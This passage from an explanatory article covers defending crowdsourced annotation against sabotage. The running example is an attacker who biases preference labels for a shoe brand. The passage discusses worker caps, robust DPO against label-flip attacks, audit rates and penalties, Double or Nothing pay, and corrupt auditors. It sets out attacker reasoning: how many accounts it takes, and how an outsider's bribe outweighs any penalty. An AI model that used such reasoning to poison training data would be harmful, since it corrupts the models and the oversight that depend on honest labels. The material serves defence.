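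In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert re-labelled 120 TikTok comments for hate speech without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the comments and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Accounts that act together can produce unanimous answers, so a requester worried about collusion should audit some unanimous items too.

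### Limiting what one worker can change

A requester can cap how many items each worker labels, which limits the damage even when attackers go undetected. If no worker may label more than four of the 400 brand comparisons, a lone attacker can lower the franker answer's share only from 70% to 69.3%. Supplying a quarter of the brand's labels would take 25 accounts instead of the five in the earlier example.

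An attacker would respond by opening more accounts, so the limit works only as well as the platform's identity checks. A limit on the whole job would also require more workers. If the shop allowed each worker only 90 of the 6,000 real answers, it would need at least 67 workers instead of the seven or eight who could do the job at 90 pages each. It would then need more gold and have fewer gold answers from which to judge each worker. Limiting only the sensitive categories avoids most of these problems, but the shop has to know which categories those are.

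A company that trains a model can also limit the influence of individual comparisons, as robust versions of DPO do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reviews earlier methods, several of which were designed for random noise and so may not protect against labels that an attacker has chosen.

### When the threat of a check is enough

Some workers will behave if they expect to lose by cheating. A penalty L that the requester applies with probability p deters a worker only if

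p × L > gain from corrupting

L includes everything the worker loses when caught, such as pay, future work and reputation. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a similar condition for people tempted to fake part of an application. In their example, faking a report of assets costs the applicant 0.2, earning a real credential costs 0.6, and getting caught costs 2. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it catches 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

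Workers who only want to avoid effort gain little from carelessness, so occasional checks are enough to deter them. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses a scheme that rewards workers for matching an expert on the items it checks and pays a flat amount on the rest. Suppose a careful answer takes extra effort that a worker values at three cents, and earns 30 cents more than a careless one when the expert checks it. Then care is worthwhile if more than 10% of the items are checked.

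Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the flat amount with a reward for agreeing with other workers. This did not reduce the number of expert checks needed in any published scheme they examined. Workers can agree by relying on something easy to see, such as the number of spelling mistakes in an essay, without judging the essay's quality.

The expert's work still grows in proportion to the number of workers. De Alfaro and colleagues avoid this with a hierarchy. The supervisor checks only the top workers, and each worker shares one item with every worker directly below. If workers in the upper layers are wrong up to 10% of the time, the penalty has to be 25% larger than it would be if a supervisor checked everyone without error.

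Checking workers on a shared item works for lazy workers, who would be careless on that item too. It works less well against a targeted attacker, because the shared item would concern the shoe brand only about 2% of the time. An attacker placed high in the hierarchy could also cause honest workers below to lose pay for labelling the brand correctly.

A worker's gain from cheating can also exceed anything the requester can take away. Suppose an outsider pays a worker $200 in advance to corrupt 20 items, and the worker has earned $100 from the job. If the worst the requester can do is withhold the $100, the expected loss p × L is at most $100, so no audit rate deters this worker. A 4% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter a contractor who also stood to lose $5,000 of future work.

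Here p is the chance that the shop catches the worker and is sure enough to act. A harsher penalty doesn't raise p, and it does more harm to honest workers whom the shop wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, although milder penalties and more checks are better for everyone taken together. They also find that the best level of auditing is just enough to deter cheating, because more audits would only add false accusations.

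Heavier penalties can also lead the requester to check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties" in models where the inspector and the inspected respond to each other. When the penalty rises, the inspector can check less often and still leave the other side indifferent between cheating and behaving honestly. Cheating stays at the same level in these models because it depends on what inspecting is worth to the inspector. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduced inspection but also deterred people more than the theory predicts. A requester who publishes its audit rate and sticks to it avoids the problem.

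### "Double or Nothing"

Some payment schemes penalize wrong answers on gold items. The best known, from *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), is designed to make workers skip questions they are unsure of. The requester chooses a confidence threshold T. A worker's pay starts at a small amount, and each correct gold answer multiplies it by 1/T. Skipping a gold item leaves the pay unchanged, and one wrong gold answer reduces it to the minimum, usually zero.

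With a threshold of one half and three gold items, the pay starts at ten cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents. Giving an answer multiplies a worker's expected pay by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if they are 90% sure of it, but by 0.8 if they are only 40% sure, in which case they do better to skip.

Shah and Zhou prove that only this scheme can both reward this behaviour and pay the minimum to someone who gets every attempted gold question wrong. A worker who guesses on three two-option gold questions expects to earn 10 cents, compared with 40 cents if each correct answer added a third of the maximum payment. In trials on Mechanical Turk, the scheme improved label quality, often by a factor of two or more, without raising the total cost.

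The proof assumes that workers try to maximise their expected pay from the requester. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) makes the same assumption in its proof for a related scheme, which lets workers tick every answer they think possible. An outsider's payment breaks this assumption. The attacker can lose at most 80 cents, so any larger payment outweighs the loss, and usually a much smaller one is enough. If 2% of the gold concerns the target brand, the chance that at least one of three gold items does is about 6%. A worker who is sure of all the other answers therefore expects to lose about five cents by lying about the brand, and would come out ahead if the outsider paid ten. Workers with a grudge or a cause may lie without being paid to.

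Raising the stakes doesn't help much because, as Shah and Zhou note, platforms let requesters withhold pay but not impose fines. A larger maximum payment gives the attacker more to lose, but the requester must also pay every honest worker more.

### When the expert disagrees with the worker

A random audit finds many honest mistakes for each act of sabotage. Suppose 0.1% of labels are corrupted, honest workers are 90% accurate, and the expert misjudges 5% of correct labels. In 3,000 audits, the expert disagrees with about 435 labels, and only three of those are sabotage.

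Even a correct audit result proves little when the answers are contested. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined chatbot comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. Among the items where the two experts agreed and the two workers agreed, the experts and workers still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

Experts can also disagree with themselves. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person whose labels served as the reference graded 232 images in May and again in August, and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most of the changes were small, and 94% of the images that got a visibility grade both times stayed within one grade.

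One bad audit result should prompt a review of the worker's other answers. If 30% of honest annotators choose the answer that flatters the brand, one such choice raises the probability that a worker is an attacker only from 2% to about 6%. Ten such choices out of ten would be far more suspicious, since an annotator with a 30% chance each time would make all ten only about six times in a million.

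A rater with a consistent slant can still be honest. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to made-up messages about mental health problems. Agreement was poor throughout and worst on suicide and self-harm, where errors are most dangerous. The disagreements were systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points between raters on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist explained their ratings with a coherent clinical approach, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged.

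The shop can separate the two cases by comparing the worker's answers about the brand with those about other brands. An honest annotator who likes kind answers will favour them for every brand, while the attacker will favour them only for the one. This requires auditing the same worker more, including outside the suspect category.

The expert who audits the labels may also be corrupt, and can approve an accomplice's labels or reverse honest ones and get the honest worker removed. The shop can make this harder by hiding workers' names from auditors, assigning items to auditors at random, and having a second expert repeat some of the audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also cites work by Rahman showing that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for the monitor to find. The shop could do this by slipping some deliberately wrong labels into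 the auditor's pile. These would act as gold for the auditor, but an auditor who protects one shoe brand would still pass unless some of them were about that brand.
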